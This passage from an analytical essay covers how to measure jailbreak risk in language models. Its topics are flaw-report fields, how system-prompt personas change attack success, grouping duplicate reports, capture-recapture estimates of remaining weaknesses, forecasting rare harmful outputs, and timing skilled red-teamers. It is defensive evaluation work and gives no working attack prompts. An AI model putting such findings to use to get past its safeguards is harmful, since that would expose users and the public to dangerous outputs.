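The reporter usually cannot tell which layers a technique has passed, so the developer would have to fill in that field from its own records. The reported effort should include failed attempts. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) also recommends stating how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts, which distinguishes a technique that works once in 20 tries from one that works every time.

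In Longpre and colleagues' survey, the existing forms range from seven fields to 53. Most record only the model's name or leave the details to an open text box, although developers told the researchers that they also need the version and the product through which the person used the model.

Those details can greatly change the result. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, kept each jailbreak fixed and changed only the model's system prompt, giving it one of five ordinary personalities. With one personality, the success rate of one attack on Llama-2-7B rose from 2 to 58 per cent. The success rate of a different attack on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54 to 2 per cent. In 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the model easier to jailbreak than it was without one. These are fairly old open models, but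 the same caution applies to jailbreak reports in general, since a jailbreak of an airline's chatbot may not work on the same model in another company's product.

### Counting weaknesses once

Ten thousand people may post the same trick, so analysts need to group reports by trick before counting them. *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of AI agents that search for flaws in mobile apps, shows how much the total depends on the unit counted. Agents succeeded in 77 test configurations, but these involved only 19 distinct vulnerabilities.

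The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, calls such repeats "variants". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines a variant as an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as one already in the database. Editors file variants under the original incident, which saves work and keeps one fault from looking like thousands of separate ones. Anthropic's public bug bounty similarly pays once for several ordinary security flaws with the same cause.

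The causes of jailbreaks are harder to identify, but analysts can use similarity as a rough guide. The correction for near-duplicates that Timm and colleagues use in their cost estimates also gives an effective number of distinct jailbreaks. If n jailbreaks count equally and the techniques in any two have an overlap of ρ, this number is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With an overlap of 0.1, 100 reports are equivalent to about 9.2 unrelated ones, and 1,000 reports to only 9.9.

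### Estimating what nobody has found

Once analysts can recognise repeats, they can use them to estimate how many weaknesses remain. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one team finds 30 weaknesses in a system and another, working independently, finds 20. Six are on both lists. The second team has found six of the first team's 30, or a fifth. If it finds a fifth of all weaknesses, its 20 imply a total of 100:

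$$N\approx\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}=\frac{30\times20}{6}=100$$

Together, the teams have found 44 different weaknesses, so about 56 remain. The estimate is rough because the overlap could easily have been four or eight by chance, which would have given a total of 150 or 75.

A larger problem is that some weaknesses are much easier to find than others. A system might have 20 easy weaknesses, each of which a team has a 50 per cent chance of finding, and 280 hard ones, each with a 5 per cent chance. On average, each team finds 24 weaknesses, ten easy and 14 hard. The expected overlap is 5.7, five easy and 0.7 hard. The formula then gives 24 × 24 / 5.7, or about 101, although the true number is 300. Both teams keep finding the same easy weaknesses, which makes the search look more complete than it is. Teams that start from the same public techniques will make this bias worse, while teams that specialise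 in different methods will overlap too little and push the estimate up.

*Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version for ordinary software, in which a company leaves the flaws found by one team unfixed to see whether a second team finds them too. The estimate applies to a static program, and stops being useful if programmers add new flaws faster than anyone fixes the old ones. An AI developer could give both teams a frozen private copy of its model, since it could hardly leave a serious jailbreak open to the public.

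The same source also mentions planting flaws deliberately to see how many the testers find. If they found eight of ten planted flaws and 40 real ones, there would be about 50 real flaws in total, provided the planted ones were as hard to find as the real ones.

Current bounties are badly suited to capture-recapture because they discourage duplicate reports, which the method depends on. Anthropic's public programme, for example, pays only for the first report of a security flaw. If jailbreak bounties follow the same rule, testers have little reason to report a weakness they suspect someone else has already found. A clearing house could pay a small amount for independent duplicates.

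### Forecasting rare failures

Capture-recapture relies on weaknesses that people have already found, but developers also want to know about failures too rare to have appeared in their tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to estimate such failures from much smaller samples.

Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each query in a test set and look at the highest values. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. They found that for large n it approximately follows

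$$-\log Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}$$

where C and k are constants fitted to the ten riskiest queries in the test. In practice, each tenfold increase in n shrinks the exponent of the probability by the same proportion. The following figures are invented.

| Riskiest query in | Probability of a harmful answer | As a power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 | −6 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 | −4 |
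| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 | −2.67 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 | −1.78 |

A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would very probably have produced no harmful answers here. But among 100,000 queries, one query should produce a harmful answer about once in 60 tries.

The researchers tested the method on Claude models with automatically generated requests about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all their tests of the worst query, 34 per cent of forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error. In most of the experiments, they measured the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but only a stand-in for useful help.

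Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much ordinary tests can miss. They put 313 harmful requests plainly to five open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when asked each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent when they sampled 10,000 answers to each. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

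False alarms by the judge explain little of the 74 per cent, unless it did much worse on Llama's answers than on Olmo's. With so many answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged just 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer to 63 per cent of requests. But this judge flagged Olmo's answers to far fewer requests, so its error rate on them must have been below about 1 in 50,000.

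Angell and colleagues also show how to measure such rare events with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly asking the model would take. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for how much more likely that version is to give each answer. If the unsafe version gave a harmful answer 10 per cent of the time, and each such answer was 1,000 times as likely to come from it as from the real model, the real model's probability of giving a harmful answer would be 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, so only the developer of a commercial model could use it on that model.

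A single query is limited evidence because small changes in wording can change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. One rephrasing of a request for ways to demean someone raised the probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

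Extrapolation can also go wrong when the test set is small. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) studies how the share of requests that a model withstands falls as an attacker tries more variations of each. The decline follows a steady curve at first, but the curve changes shape once the hardest request in the set determines what is left. After that, it describes only that request instead of the whole range of requests that attackers might make. The change happens later when the test set is larger.

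These methods extrapolate from a few attempts at one kind of behaviour to many attempts at the same kind, so they don't forecast grave failures from trivial ones. Ten million requests for profanity would give an excellent estimate of how often a model swears, but couldn't be used to estimate how often it would help with a pathogen.

### When attackers adapt

Unlike mechanical failures, jailbreaks come from people who can study what worked before and copy it, so past success rates may be a poor guide to future ones. A success rate of one in 100,000 for random attempts is useful only until somebody publishes a technique that works nine times in ten. Jones and colleagues' forecasts have this limitation because they assume that future queries will resemble the test queries and that attackers will not adjust to the model's answers.

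AI safeguards also change faster than reactor equipment. A developer can retrain a classifier within days, while a reactor's emergency pumps may stay in place for decades. At 20 reports per million attempts, a version that received 250,000 attempts before its replacement would produce about five reports. If the next version halved that rate, it would produce two or three over the same number of attempts, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Combining several versions would give larger numbers, but the resulting rate would be an average that might not describe any of them.

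A developer that regulators or customers judge by viral jailbreaks also has an incentive to patch the weaknesses that produce them. If a model has 50 weaknesses and ten of them produce all the viral jailbreaks, patching those ten will bring the public count to zero while 40 weaknesses remain. BP's injury rate misled its executives in a similar way, even though it measured real injuries.

These objections rule out using the number of public jailbreaks to measure catastrophic risk, but they are less damaging to measurements planned in advance.

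Unannounced test requests would make it harder for a developer to patch only the famous cases. An outside body could send requests through ordinary accounts, using techniques it had never published. It would keep part of the test set secret and unchanged between rounds, and replace the rest. If viral jailbreaks fell by 80 per cent but the secret techniques worked as often as before, the developer had probably patched only the publicly known jailbreaks. With 400 independent requests in each round, a fall from 40 successes to 20 would be hard to attribute to chance.

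Such requests normally break the terms of use, so the testers would need the developer's permission in principle, but they would not tell it when or from which accounts they would test. The developer would ban some of their accounts through its monitoring, and how long it took to do so would be useful data. However, unannounced tests are too small to measure very rare failures. If none of 400 requests about pathogens succeeded, the true success rate could still be about 0.75 per cent.

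For grave domains, the time that skilled testers need to find a jailbreak is more informative than the number of jailbreaks. Testers can adapt to the system as a real attacker would, so this measure accounts for the adaptation that makes success rates unreliable. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, reported that this time rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours. A search that finds nothing is also informative. Cunningham and colleagues' testers spent 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If such jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate, the rule of three puts that rate below about one per 580 hours for testers of that kind.

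The effort needed to find a jailbreak depends on the testers and their tools. Testers with better AI assistants than they had last year might break an unchanged system in a fifth of the time. The developer can correct for this by keeping a frozen copy of last year's system and asking the same testers to attack both. Suppose the old system took ten hours to break last year and takes two now, while the new system takes ten. The new safeguards are five times as hard to break with current tools, but attackers have also become five times as fast, so finding a jailbreak still takes them ten hours.

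Bounty prices are a cruder measure of effort, but outsiders can see them without a developer's help. OpenAI may have doubled its reward for a universal biological jailbreak because such jailbreaks had become harder to find, because it wanted more people to look, or because a stronger model had made each find more important. An unclaimed reward would be better evidence of difficulty if the company also published how many people had tried for it and for how long.
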